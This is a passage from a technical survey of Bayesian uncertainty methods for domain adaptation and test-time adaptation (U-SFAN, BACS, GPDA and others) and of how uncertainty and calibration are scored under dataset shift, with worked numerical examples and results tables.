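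Roy and colleagues' method, U-SFAN, begins with an ordinary source model. One extra pass through the source data, before anyone discards them, fits a Laplace approximation to the weights of the last layer. During adaptation, U-SFAN draws several sets of last-layer weights for each target image, averages the predicted probabilities, and computes the entropy H of that average. The image's entropy term then gets the weight

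exp(−H)

With H in nats, the weight is 1 for a certain prediction and 1/k for an even split between k classes, so even the most uncertain image has some influence.

Suppose the score for "car" is 4 higher than the score for "truck" in a two-class problem. A point estimate gives "car" a probability of 0.98, and the weight is 0.91. If the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 4 across the posterior, the averaged probability is about 0.82 and the weight is 0.62. Doubling the image's features doubles both the difference and its standard deviation. The point estimate's probability rises to 0.9997, but the averaged probability stays below 0.84 however large the features become. Larger features could therefore bring GPDA's hinge loss to zero, but they cannot give an image full weight in U-SFAN.

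The weight depends on predictive entropy, not variance, so it is 0.5 both for a photograph too blurred to tell a car from a truck and for a sharp one on which the classifiers are evenly split. That seems reasonable here, since neither photograph is a good example to learn from.

Roy and colleagues show how equal weights can fail, using an example with three classes of points. After a strong shift, most of the blue class's target points lay in the region that the source model labels red. Unweighted training made the model more confident that they were red and completely flipped the decision boundaries. With the weights, the distant blue points had little influence, and training produced the correct boundaries. Under a mild shift, training worked with or without the weights. The weights contain no information about where the blue points belong, so the correction probably came from the term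 that encourages even class proportions, which U-SFAN leaves unweighted.

That term assumes that the classes are equally common in the target domain. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes label shift, in which class proportions change but each class looks the same as before, and gives medical screening as an example. If 5% of the people in the target domain are ill, the term pushes the model towards classifying half of them as ill.

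The table gives accuracy in per cent on real images. The method in the middle column uses the same weighting formula but computes the entropy from a single set of weights.

| Benchmark | No weights | Weights from a point estimate | Weights from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 70.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| Office-Home, with classes missing from the source | 71.5 | – | 73.5 |
| *VisDA* | 80.3 | – | 81.2 |
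| DomainNet | 22.0 | – | 26.1 |

On Office-Home, about half of the 1.3-point gain comes from using any weights at all, and the rest, 0.6 points, comes from the posterior. That 0.6 points is small, and the table doesn't show variation across runs. The three largest gains, about 3 points each, are on the three tasks with clip art as the target, where the unweighted method was least accurate. This fits the claim that weights matter most under strong shift.

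The DomainNet results support the same claim, with one exception. Accuracy over the other styles rose by 7.6 points when the source domain was photographs, but fell from 10.8% to 10.4% when it was quick line drawings. Weighting can only help if the source model classifies enough target images correctly and its uncertainty distinguishes them from the rest, and at 10% accuracy there may be too few correct ones. The DomainNet comparison doesn't include weights from a point estimate, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on using a posterior.

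The gain also shrinks when the baseline improves. The full SHOT method adds provisional labels, assigned by nearest class centre. Adding posterior weights to that version raised accuracy from 71.8% to 71.9% on Office-Home and from 82.4% to 82.7% on VisDA.

Weights are the natural choice if some target images belong to no source class. GPDA would assign a photograph of an unknown object to some known class by a wide margin, whereas U-SFAN would give it little weight. On the version of Office-Home that includes such objects, weighting gained 2 points.

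### Confident classifiers that disagree

Zhou and Levine's BACS lowers the uncertainty of each classifier but keeps the disagreement between them. It trains ten networks on the source data from different random starts and fits a Gaussian q to the weights around each one, with a separate variance for every weight. At test time the source data are gone, and q stands in for them. With m unlabelled target inputs, each network adjusts its weights w to maximise

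log q(w) − (a/m) Σⱼ H(Y | xⱼ, w)

where H is the entropy of that network's own prediction for input xⱼ and a sets the strength of the entropy term. BACS then averages the ten adapted networks' predictions.

The entropy term encodes the clear-label assumption, and averaging the adapted networks' predictions offsets the overconfidence that this term causes. If seven of ten networks classify a photograph as a car and three as a truck, each with near certainty, the average probability of a car is about 0.7.

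Zhou and Levine tested BACS on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. The table gives accuracy in per cent and log loss at the most severe level of corruption. TENT is an earlier method that minimises entropy by changing only the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation, and it uses no posterior. All methods after the first row also recompute the normalisation statistics on the target images.

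| Adaptation | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ten networks | Log loss, one network | Log loss, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 61.7 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| Normalisation statistics only | 82.4 | 86.0 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| TENT | 84.3 | 87.3 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| BACS | 84.8 | 87.8 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new normalisation statistics, which involve neither entropy nor a posterior. Averaging ten networks raises the accuracy of either form of entropy minimisation by about 3 points and nearly halves the log loss. With a single network, running TENT for five passes through the target images instead of one raised accuracy to 85.2% but worsened the log loss from 0.79 to 0.85, as expected if the network was becoming overconfident.

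BACS beats the TENT ensemble by only 0.5 points, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the posterior term, because BACS adapts every weight and TENT adapts only a small fraction of them. The lead was similar on ImageNet-C (63.0% to 62.4%) and larger on ImageNet-R (47.3% to 45.8%), a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. When the target images are ordinary CIFAR-10 images, BACS scores almost the same as the unadapted ensemble, at 96.0% against 96.1%.

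Removing the posterior term gives a better test, and the result depends on the shift. On many of ImageNet-C's corruptions, adapting all the weights without the term drove accuracy close to zero. A network can minimise entropy by confidently giving every image the same label, and nothing else in the objective prevents this. The term does not always prevent low accuracy, since BACS, which includes it, also scored close to zero on images with the most severe change in contrast.

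The same posterior term hurt adaptation from SVHN's house numbers to MNIST's handwritten digits. After ten passes through the target images, BACS reached 86.3% accuracy, slightly below the TENT ensemble's 86.9%. Without the term, BACS reached 93.0%, and its log loss fell from 0.56 to 0.24. Zhou and Levine conclude that the Gaussian held the weights too close to their starting values.

Both results have the same explanation. The width of q shows how far each weight can move before predictions on the source data get worse. This is a good limit if a classifier for the target domain lies close to one for the source, which is plausible when the target images are source images with noise or blur. But it gives little indication of how far the weights must move for the classifier to recognize handwriting. For ImageNet, Zhou and Levine set the strength of the term using labeled images with four other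 kinds of corruption, which is sensible if the target images are also corrupted but not if the shift is unknown.

### Equally low entropy, unequal accuracy

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep several adapted classifiers. They ran DeYO, an entropy-minimising method, five times on images with heavy zoom blur, one image at a time, and changed only the random seed between runs.

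| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5 |

The entropies differ by about 3%, but the accuracies differ by 12 points. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-worst accuracy, so someone without labels would have had no way to choose between these networks.

Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the model's normalisation parameters θ at once and average the predictions. In one version the copies sample from a distribution proportional to

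exp(−entropy loss) × exp(−(γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²)

where θ₀ holds the source model's values and γ sets how strongly the copies stay near them. This has the same form as BACS's objective, but the second factor limits every parameter equally, whereas BACS learns a separate width for each weight.

All the copies start from the same source model, and Shamsi and colleagues observed that copies adapted independently tend to follow similar paths. They therefore add a term to keep the copies different. The variant that worked best discourages the copies from being sensitive to the same changes in the input. Another variant rewards them for making different predictions. It lowers each copy's entropy but increases the disagreement between copies, which GPDA is designed to remove.

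Shamsi and colleagues report gains of 3–4% on mixtures of corruptions, 2–3% when images arrive one at a time, and 1–2.5% under label shift. With single images and a vision transformer, a plain average of several adapted copies gained 2.2 points over DeYO without the extra term, so much of the benefit there seems to come from having several copies.

A general Bayesian account of these methods comes from Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*. Whenever a new batch of unlabelled inputs arrives, they update the posterior by the rule

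new posterior ∝ old posterior × exp(−β × loss on the new inputs)

BACS is a special case of the framework, with a single update and entropy as the loss. TENT starts from a point estimate instead of a source posterior. The framework lets the parameters drift between batches, so the classifier can follow gradual changes such as those between seasons.

β sets how much influence the unlabelled inputs have relative to the source labels. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood fixes this balance. Entropy is not a likelihood, so someone has to choose β, and the width of the posterior depends on that choice. I would not treat this width as a calibrated uncertainty unless target labels had confirmed its calibration.

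Corrales and Ríos Insua note an exception in which β can be 1. If the model also describes the distribution of inputs in each class, the unlabelled inputs have a genuine likelihood. Seeger's result that unlabelled inputs leave an ordinary posterior unchanged does not apply here, because the same parameters determine both the inputs and the labels.

Two methods from 2025 model each class's features as a Gaussian distribution. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) computes the distributions in closed form, so adaptation needs no gradient descent, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy across a range of shifts. *BayesTTA* (2025) updates the distributions as the data change over time and uses statistical tests to choose their shapes. It works with models such as CLIP but still needs hand-set parameters. Both methods depend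 on each class's features staying recognisably clustered. If the features of truck photographs fall within the bus distribution, estimating that distribution's shape more accurately won't separate the trucks from the buses.

### Raising variance where source data are scarce

In *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) do the opposite of GPDA by training the predictive variance to be high on target inputs that look unlike the source. They argue that an exact posterior with a suitable prior would already be uncertain there, but that practical approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout are often too confident. They use the unlabelled inputs to identify where these approximations need correcting.

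The method turns the variance V(x) into a guess about which domain an input comes from. The guessed probability of "target" is V/(1 + V), and a penalty applies the usual log loss to that guess:

Σ log(1 + V(x)) over source inputs + Σ log(1 + 1/V(x)) over target inputs

A variance of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.10 on a source input and 2.40 on a target input, and a variance of 10 gives the reverse. The penalty printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would contradict the paper's own description. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss for fitting the source labels.

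Chan and colleagues let the dropout rate depend on the input so that the variance can change. A small extra network takes x as input and outputs the share of units to switch off. A higher share makes the passes through the main network differ more. Target inputs can therefore affect the variance directly, which is not possible in GPDA.

Taken alone, the penalty is lowest when V(x) equals the number of target examples at x divided by the number of source examples there. This is the density ratio from Germain and colleagues' bound, multiplied by the relative size of the two datasets. Chan and colleagues wanted variance to be highest where source data are scarcest, but the penalty gives only moderate variance to a type of patient who is equally rare in both domains, however few source examples there are.

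The main experiment predicts deaths from prostate cancer. The source data cover 240,486 American patients, and the target data cover 10,086 British patients, who were older on average (70 versus 66). Because there were no target labels, the hyperparameters were tuned on a validation set of American patients chosen to resemble the British ones. In the table, the risk score is the probability that a patient who died ranks above one who survived. The error score is the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher spread than a right one, and chance is 0.5 for both scores.

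| Method | Risk score | Error score | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
| Dropout with one learned rate | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.151 |
| Input-dependent dropout, no penalty | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.197 |
| Input-dependent dropout with penalty | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.130 |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty, which raised the error score by 0.049 and the risk score by 0.025. Both increases exceed the reported margins of about 0.01. This comparison is cleaner than any published test of GPDA's variance term on photographs.

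The penalty increased the average standard deviation on misclassified patients from 0.068 to 0.110, but it narrowed the average interval on British patients from 0.197 to 0.130. "Raising" is therefore a loose description of its effect. Chan and colleagues also counted patients whom a doctor might wrongly leave untreated because their predicted risk was below 15%. If an expert reviewed every case whose interval extended above that threshold, 189 more patients would get treatment with the penalty, compared with 18 without it.

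The method's assumption held for these patients. Those with wrong predictions were 74 years old on average, and their average PSA level (a blood marker for the disease) was 28.6, compared with 14.8 in the American data. The errors were therefore concentrated among people who were poorly represented in the source data.

I doubt that the penalty would work as well on *VisDA*. American and British patients are similar enough that only some British patients look unusual, but a network can tell almost any photograph from a rendering. The penalty would therefore favour a high variance on nearly every photograph, and the variance could not separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

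A prior that depends on new inputs can have a similar effect without domain labels. Slavutsky and Blei's prior stays close to its source-only form when the new inputs are few or resemble the training data, and changes more as they become more numerous and unusual.

### Making uncertainty equal in both domains

Classifiers are usually less certain about target images than source images, and several methods train a network to close that gap. *Bayesian Uncertainty Matching for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) runs each image through a dropout network 12 times and penalises the squared difference between source and target uncertainty. The source labels keep uncertainty low on source images, so the penalty mostly lowers it on target images.

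Wen and colleagues also use uncertainty as a weight. A second network learns to tell the domains apart by their features, as in DANN, and images above an uncertainty threshold have no influence on that part of the training. When they removed six of Office-31's 31 classes from the target, their combined method scored 64.9%, compared with 53.9% for the unadapted network and 52.7% for DANN. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the weights or the matching.

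Wen and colleagues tried predictive entropy and predictive variance as measures of uncertainty, and entropy did consistently better on digits. They suggest that variance does not distinguish a prediction split among several classes from one that is merely noisy. Another likely reason is that their formula uses the variance of the pre-softmax scores without comparing it with the top class's lead, as GPDA does.

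*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Calibrating Uncertainties* (Han, Zou and colleagues, 2019) also uses "calibrating" to mean lowering uncertainty about target data. Its loss adds a generalised form of target entropy to the ordinary source loss. On *VisDA*, a version that trains on its own most confident predictions averaged 76.8% (standard deviation 2.7) over five runs with an ordinary network and 80.6% (standard deviation 1.4) with a Bayesian one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. Before adaptation, the Bayesian network was slightly worse, at 46.0% against 48.0%. However, the spread in the Bayesian network's predictions seems to come mainly from an extra output that predicts how noisy the scores are for each image, so the result supports averaging over noisy scores more than averaging over a posterior.

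*Mitigating Uncertainty of Classifier for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that a network may also become more certain because of an image's background rather than the object. Its method therefore matches maps of the regions that make the classifier certain, as well as the predicted probabilities. On four Office-31 tasks with a ResNet-50, matching only the probabilities gave 83.1% accuracy, matching only the maps gave 83.9%, and matching both gave 84.7%.

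Training a network to be equally uncertain on source and target data is right if the two domains are equally hard once it has adapted. If the target hospital's scanner produces blurrier images than the source hospital's, a well-adapted classifier should stay less certain on those images, and forcing its uncertainty to match would make it overconfident.

### Using variance to choose what to label

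These assumptions matter less if someone can label a few target images. *Certainty and Uncertainty Guided Active Domain Adaptation* (Safaei, VS and Patel, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to choose which images to label. For each class, it uses the features of the images already labelled as that class to compute the posterior variance of every unlabelled image that the network assigns to it. A person then labels the images with the highest variance.

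Unlike GPDA, the method scales the features to length 1, so the kernel depends on distance. If the only labelled image has similarity s to an unlabelled image, the unlabelled image has variance 1 − s², which is 0.19 for s = 0.9 and 0.75 for s = 0.5. Images with high variance therefore look unlike the known examples of their supposed class, and may be unusual members of it or mistakes. A person labels them to determine which, so the method does not rely on a guess about how often the majority is right.

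On Office-Home, Safaei and colleagues labelled 5% of the target images over five rounds, or roughly 120 to 220 images depending on the target domain. An adaptation method with no target labels reached 69.6% accuracy. Labelling randomly chosen images raised accuracy to 71.6%, while labelling the same number of high-variance images raised it to 74.9%, a gain more than twice as large.

The full method also accepts the network's own labels for its most confident predictions and trains more often on classes with high variance. It reached 76.2% accuracy. When Safaei and colleagues kept the confident labels and the adaptation loss but chose images by predictive entropy, accuracy was 74.2%. In a separate test, the extra training on high-variance classes added 0.5 points, so the choice of images probably accounts for about 1.5 points of the 2-point difference.

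## How are uncertainty estimates scored on shifted data?

Uncertainty estimates, like predictions, can be checked against a labelled sample of target images. The right check depends on how the estimates will be used. If a clinic can refer a tenth of its cases to an expert, the estimates need good ranking, which means wrong predictions should look less certain than right ones. If a doctor sees the stated probabilities, those probabilities need calibration, which means about nine in ten predictions stated at 90% should be right. A classifier can have either property without the other.

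The usual ranking score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For errors, it is the probability that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Chan and colleagues used this score to assess error detection for British cancer patients. The scores for detecting house numbers were also AUROCs, but they compared unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones.

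We can also test ranking by abstaining. We discard the most uncertain predictions, compute the accuracy of the rest, and repeat this for every share discarded. The area under the curve of accuracy against share discarded summarises the method's performance, but it also rises when the classifier is more accurate, so it doesn't measure ranking alone.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, the probability given to the predicted class, and computes

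ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Blørstad and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

Log loss (the negative log likelihood) and the Brier score evaluate the whole predicted distribution. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that ignores the input and always states the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless.

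### A good ranking with bad probabilities

Suppose three models give ten photographs the same labels in a two-class problem, and eight of the labels are right. The models differ only in their confidence.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on six photographs, all labelled correctly | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the other four, two labelled correctly | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
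| AUROC for errors | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy after abstaining on four | 100% | 80% on average | 100% |
| ECE, 15 bins | 0.17 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Log loss | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks its predictions well, since both mistakes are among the four photographs with lower confidence. But its confidence on those four is 95%, and it gets half of them right. Model B does not rank its predictions at all, but it scores better than A on ECE, log loss and the Brier score. Model C keeps A's ranking and corrects the probabilities, and it has the best log loss and Brier score.

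The Brier score can be split into parts that show this. Half the score in the table equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three models, because each is right eight times in ten. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, and it is 0.06 for A and C and zero for B. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration, and it is 0.081 for A, zero for B and 0.001 for C.

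ECE depends on the choice of bins. With 15 bins, A's two confidence levels fall in the same bin, and its ECE is 0.17. With narrower bins that separate them, its ECE is 0.19. ECE also leaves out the probabilities of every class except the predicted one.

The two proper scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If A had given a wrong label a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the log loss for that photograph would rise from 3.0 to 6.9, but the Brier score only from 1.81 to 2.00. A few confident mistakes can therefore decide a comparison by log loss. Published Brier scores also use different scales. Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which would halve the Brier scores in the table.

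### GPDA's own test

Kim and colleagues tested GPDA's uncertainty on the adaptation from SVHN's house numbers to MNIST's handwritten digits. For each test digit they took the two classes with the highest mean scores and measured how far apart their posteriors were, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance = ¼ log[¼ (σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The first term is zero when the standard deviations are equal. In the earlier worked example, the photograph's means for car and truck were 0.8 apart. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the distance is 0.89. Halving the standard deviations raises the distance to 3.56 and reduces the share of draws in which truck exceeds car from about 3% to 0.01%. The predicted label is still car, so whether it is correct doesn't change.

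Kim and colleagues plotted separate histograms of the distance for correct and incorrect predictions. Early in training, the distances were small in both groups. After convergence, most correct predictions had large distances and the incorrect ones had small distances. They conclude that the distance indicates whether a prediction is trustworthy.

GPDA's hinge loss rewards a wider gap and a smaller standard deviation on every target image, whatever its true label, so the distances should grow during training even if the uncertainty is worthless. The difference between the two groups after training is better evidence that the uncertainty is useful, because the target loss never uses the labels that define the groups. The test digits also came from MNIST's standard test set, not from the images used for adaptation. Multiplying all the features by five can bring the hinge loss to zero without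 changing agreement, but it leaves the distance the same.

The histograms can't show whether the variance contributes anything. Errors tend to lie near the decision boundary for any reasonable classifier, so the gap between the means might separate the groups just as well without σ. An appendix repeats the test with the Bayes error, the chance of assigning a score to the wrong one of the two distributions. With equal standard deviations, this is a fixed function of the Bhattacharyya distance, so it ranks the images identically and adds little. The threshold in its formula is also wrong, since it gives 2.67 for the photograph above instead of 1.6, the midpoint between the means of 2.0 and 1.2.

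Kim and colleagues compared GPDA with Saito and colleagues' adversarial method. Because that method has no posterior, they measured its confidence by the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest class probabilities. They report more overlap between correct and incorrect predictions for the adversarial method, including more confident mistakes. But this log-ratio grows in proportion to the gap between scores, whereas the Bhattacharyya distance used for GPDA grows with its square, so the two horizontal axes are not comparable. The adversarial method also made about twice as many mistakes on this task, so it would make more confident mistakes even if it ranked its predictions by confidence as well as GPDA did.

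An AUROC for errors would have avoided both problems, because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked and not on how many are wrong. A stronger test would report it for the Bhattacharyya distance, the gap between means alone, and the highest class probability, using the same trained network. If the AUROC for the Bhattacharyya distance were no higher than the other two, the variance would add nothing. The test would also need GPDA's ECE and log loss, since a Bhattacharyya distance is not a probability and cannot be calibrated. VisDA would be a more demanding target domain than MNIST, where only about 180 of the 10,000 test digits are misclassified.

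### Calibration decays as the shift grows

Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift in the same year as GPDA. They trained and tuned each method on source data alone, then tested it on increasingly altered inputs. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 types of distortion at five strengths each, 80 in total. For a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced categories with random ones at a chosen rate. They also tested news articles on topics absent from training. No predicted label can be right for these articles, so they could only check whether confidence fell.

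Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift increased. Good calibration on source data usually did not carry over to shifted data. This was clearest for temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the scores by a constant T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out source data. If two classes' scores differ by 4, the higher class gets a probability of 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight shifts, but it rose significantly under stronger ones. On the advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the unscaled network.

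Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Ordinary networks with twice as many filters didn't match the ensembles under medium or heavy shift, though Abe and colleagues later found a wider network that matched an ensemble.

The results most relevant to GPDA concern posteriors over the last layer. One method, which like GPDA gives each last-layer weight an independent Gaussian, did worse than an ordinary network on distorted photographs and on house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian process as the last layer, with 100 inducing points per class, was no better. These results undermine the idea that a last-layer posterior learned from source labels will automatically give good warnings about shifted inputs. They don't measure GPDA's uncertainty after adaptation, because none of these models saw target images in training.

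The exception was MNIST, where a variational posterior over every layer had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier scores under heavy shift. This method was very hard to get working on larger problems, and ensembles outperformed it on the photographs. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence about photographs, and Kim and colleagues' histograms come only from MNIST.

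### What later work changed

Artificial distortions may not represent the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, and wildlife photographs from new places. They combined five ways of training the models with ten ways of recalibrating them after training. To keep the test realistic, they set the strength of each training method using only source data.

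Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, whichever other method they were combined with. A newer finding is that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned models, with each member recalibrated before averaging.

For a single model, the most effective step was adding a few images unrelated to the task to the recalibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, even for medical classifiers. The idea came from a method that gives each image its own temperature, based on the overall size of its scores. But simpler methods also became more robust with the same images, so the images account for much of the improvement. They probably work by lowering confidence generally, which would also explain why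 better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on source data. In ensembles, adding them made this trade-off worse.

A lower calibration error doesn't always mean a better model. Blørstad and colleagues compared four methods on Californian house prices, a regression task in which good calibration means that a 90% prediction interval contains the true price 90% of the time. On the shifted test set, a single network had the best calibration, but its predictions were far less accurate than those of the deep ensemble, which had the best log loss.

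| Shifted Californian data | Single network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Average predicted variance | 0.04 | 0.42 |

On average, the single network understated its squared error about sevenfold, and the ensemble overstated its own thirteenfold. The single network's intervals could still be better calibrated because coverage measures how often prices fall outside the intervals, not how far outside. Most of its squared error probably came from a minority of houses with extreme inputs. Metrics can also conflict in classification. When Zhou and Levine ran entropy minimisation for longer, accuracy improved but log loss got worse.

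### Recalibrating for the target domain

Temperature scaling fails under shift because it picks the constant that suits source data. Under covariate shift there is an exact correction in principle. If the source domain covers every target input, then

average loss on target = average over source of r(x) × loss, where r(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Here r(x) is the density ratio from Germain and colleagues' bound, applied to inputs alone. Minimising the weighted source loss therefore gives the best temperature for the target domain without target labels.

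For example, suppose 90% of source images are crisp and 10% are blurred, while the target domain has equal numbers of each. A classifier states 95% confidence on every image, but it is right on 95% of crisp images and 70% of blurred ones. Ordinary recalibration would lower its confidence to 92.5%, the source accuracy. Weighting crisp images by 0.56 and blurred ones by 5, to match the target domain, would lower it to 82.5%, the average accuracy there. That confidence is still too low for crisp images and too high for blurred ones.

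The weights also reduce the effective sample size. Of 1,000 held-out source images, the 100 blurred images supply half of the total weight. The sample is then equivalent to about 360 equally weighted images, by a standard formula, (Σr)² / Σr².

A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to tell the domains apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of images from each domain and gives an image a probability q of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is q/(1 − q). On *VisDA* such a classifier would be almost perfect, so nearly every rendering would get a weight close to zero and a few unusual ones would determine the temperature.

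Estimating the ratio on adapted features would make the weights look more reasonable, but it could hide the most important errors. If GPDA maps photographs of trucks to the same features as rendered buses, the source images with those features are labeled as buses, so recalibration leaves the classifier confident in the wrong label.

Roschewitz and colleagues review some methods that avoid density ratios. One randomly alters held-out source images before choosing the temperature, which works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real shift. Another learns to predict the temperature for a new domain, but needs several labelled domains for training. A third, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature for each image according to the distance to its nearest neighbours in the network's features. In their experiments, methods designed for shift did not always perform much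 better than simpler ones.

Labelling some target images is more dependable. Fitting a single temperature takes few labels, since 100 randomly chosen images are enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

### Which decisions does a score represent?

The choice of score also implies a view about what the predictions are for. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for yes-or-no decisions. Let c be the loss from a false alarm as a share of the combined loss from a false alarm and a missed case. The best policy is to act whenever the predicted probability f exceeds c. A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 15%, as in Chan and colleagues' example, has c = 0.15 and regards a missed case as nearly six times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

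If the case is positive, a prediction of f leads to a miss for every c above f, and each miss costs 1 − c. Adding up these costs with a weight π(c) for each value of c gives

score = ∫ (1 − c) π(c) dc, from c = f to c = 1

With π(c) = 2 this is (1 − f)², the Brier score for one class. With π(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) it is −log f, the log loss. Putting all the weight on c = 0.5 gives accuracy. Log loss gives decisions with c = 0.01 about 25 times the weight of decisions with c = 0.5, so it mostly reflects cases where one kind of mistake does almost no harm. No weighting produces ECE, because how much one prediction changes ECE depends on the others in its bin, while the harm from a decision about one patient does not depend on the other patients.

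Schneider and colleagues call all of these weightings pathological and propose scores with weights chosen to match plausible decisions. That criticism seems too harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows the costs. But someone who knows that c is close to 0.15 should use a score that puts most of its weight near that value.

They tested the proposal by ranking ten models on each of five classification and five regression datasets, then checking whether each score put the models in the same order as their usefulness in decisions. When the decision was to pick the few best candidates from a large pool, most conventional scores had little or no relation to usefulness. Unsurprisingly, the new scores agreed best with the decisions they were built for.

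A case study on wind power is more independent, because the payoffs come from an electricity market. An operator bids a day ahead, pays for any shortfall or surplus, and does best to bid only when the forecast is certain enough. Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Its median was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for log loss, and 0.16 for both of the new scores tested. With ten models, 0.16 means about 26 of the 45 pairs are in the right order, against 22.5 by chance. The new scores did better than the old ones, but their ranges over resampled test sets extended below zero.

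### Finding errors and finding strangers

Many papers judge uncertainty estimates by whether they detect inputs from another dataset. This test needs no class labels for those inputs, but estimates that do well on it may not be good at identifying the classifier's errors. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, ran both tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50 networks and averaged the results over three runs.

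The test for finding errors let each method abstain on its most uncertain images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The test for finding unfamiliar inputs used photographs of textures and of wildlife from outside ImageNet's classes, and deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network. Neither test quite matches domain adaptation, in which the inputs are unfamiliar but the classes are the same. The error test matters more for GPDA, because GPDA aims to make every photograph of a truck look familiar.

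Hofman and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which examples to label, as Safaei and colleagues did with Gaussian-process variance. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose top two class probabilities are closest. Most did not even beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat the ordinary network with margin sampling, but mainly because they were better classifiers. They matched it even when their training examples were chosen at random.

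In all of these labelling experiments, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty alone. This weakens the case for predictive variance, which aims to measure only the epistemic part. It also suggests that the log-ratio Kim and colleagues used as a makeshift measure for the adversarial method is a demanding baseline for GPDA, because it is a kind of margin.

### How far one run can mislead

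Scores may differ considerably between training runs. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, 2026) measured this variation for six methods on five small regression datasets. For each training size, they drew 50 training sets, trained every method on each, and scored the trained models on a fixed test set. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numerical predictions. It takes the squared error in the predicted probability that the value lies below a threshold, and adds this up over all thresholds.

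From the 50 results, they computed the probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average CRPS than a deep ensemble. In the table, values near 1 favour dropout and values near 0 favour the ensemble.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
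| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

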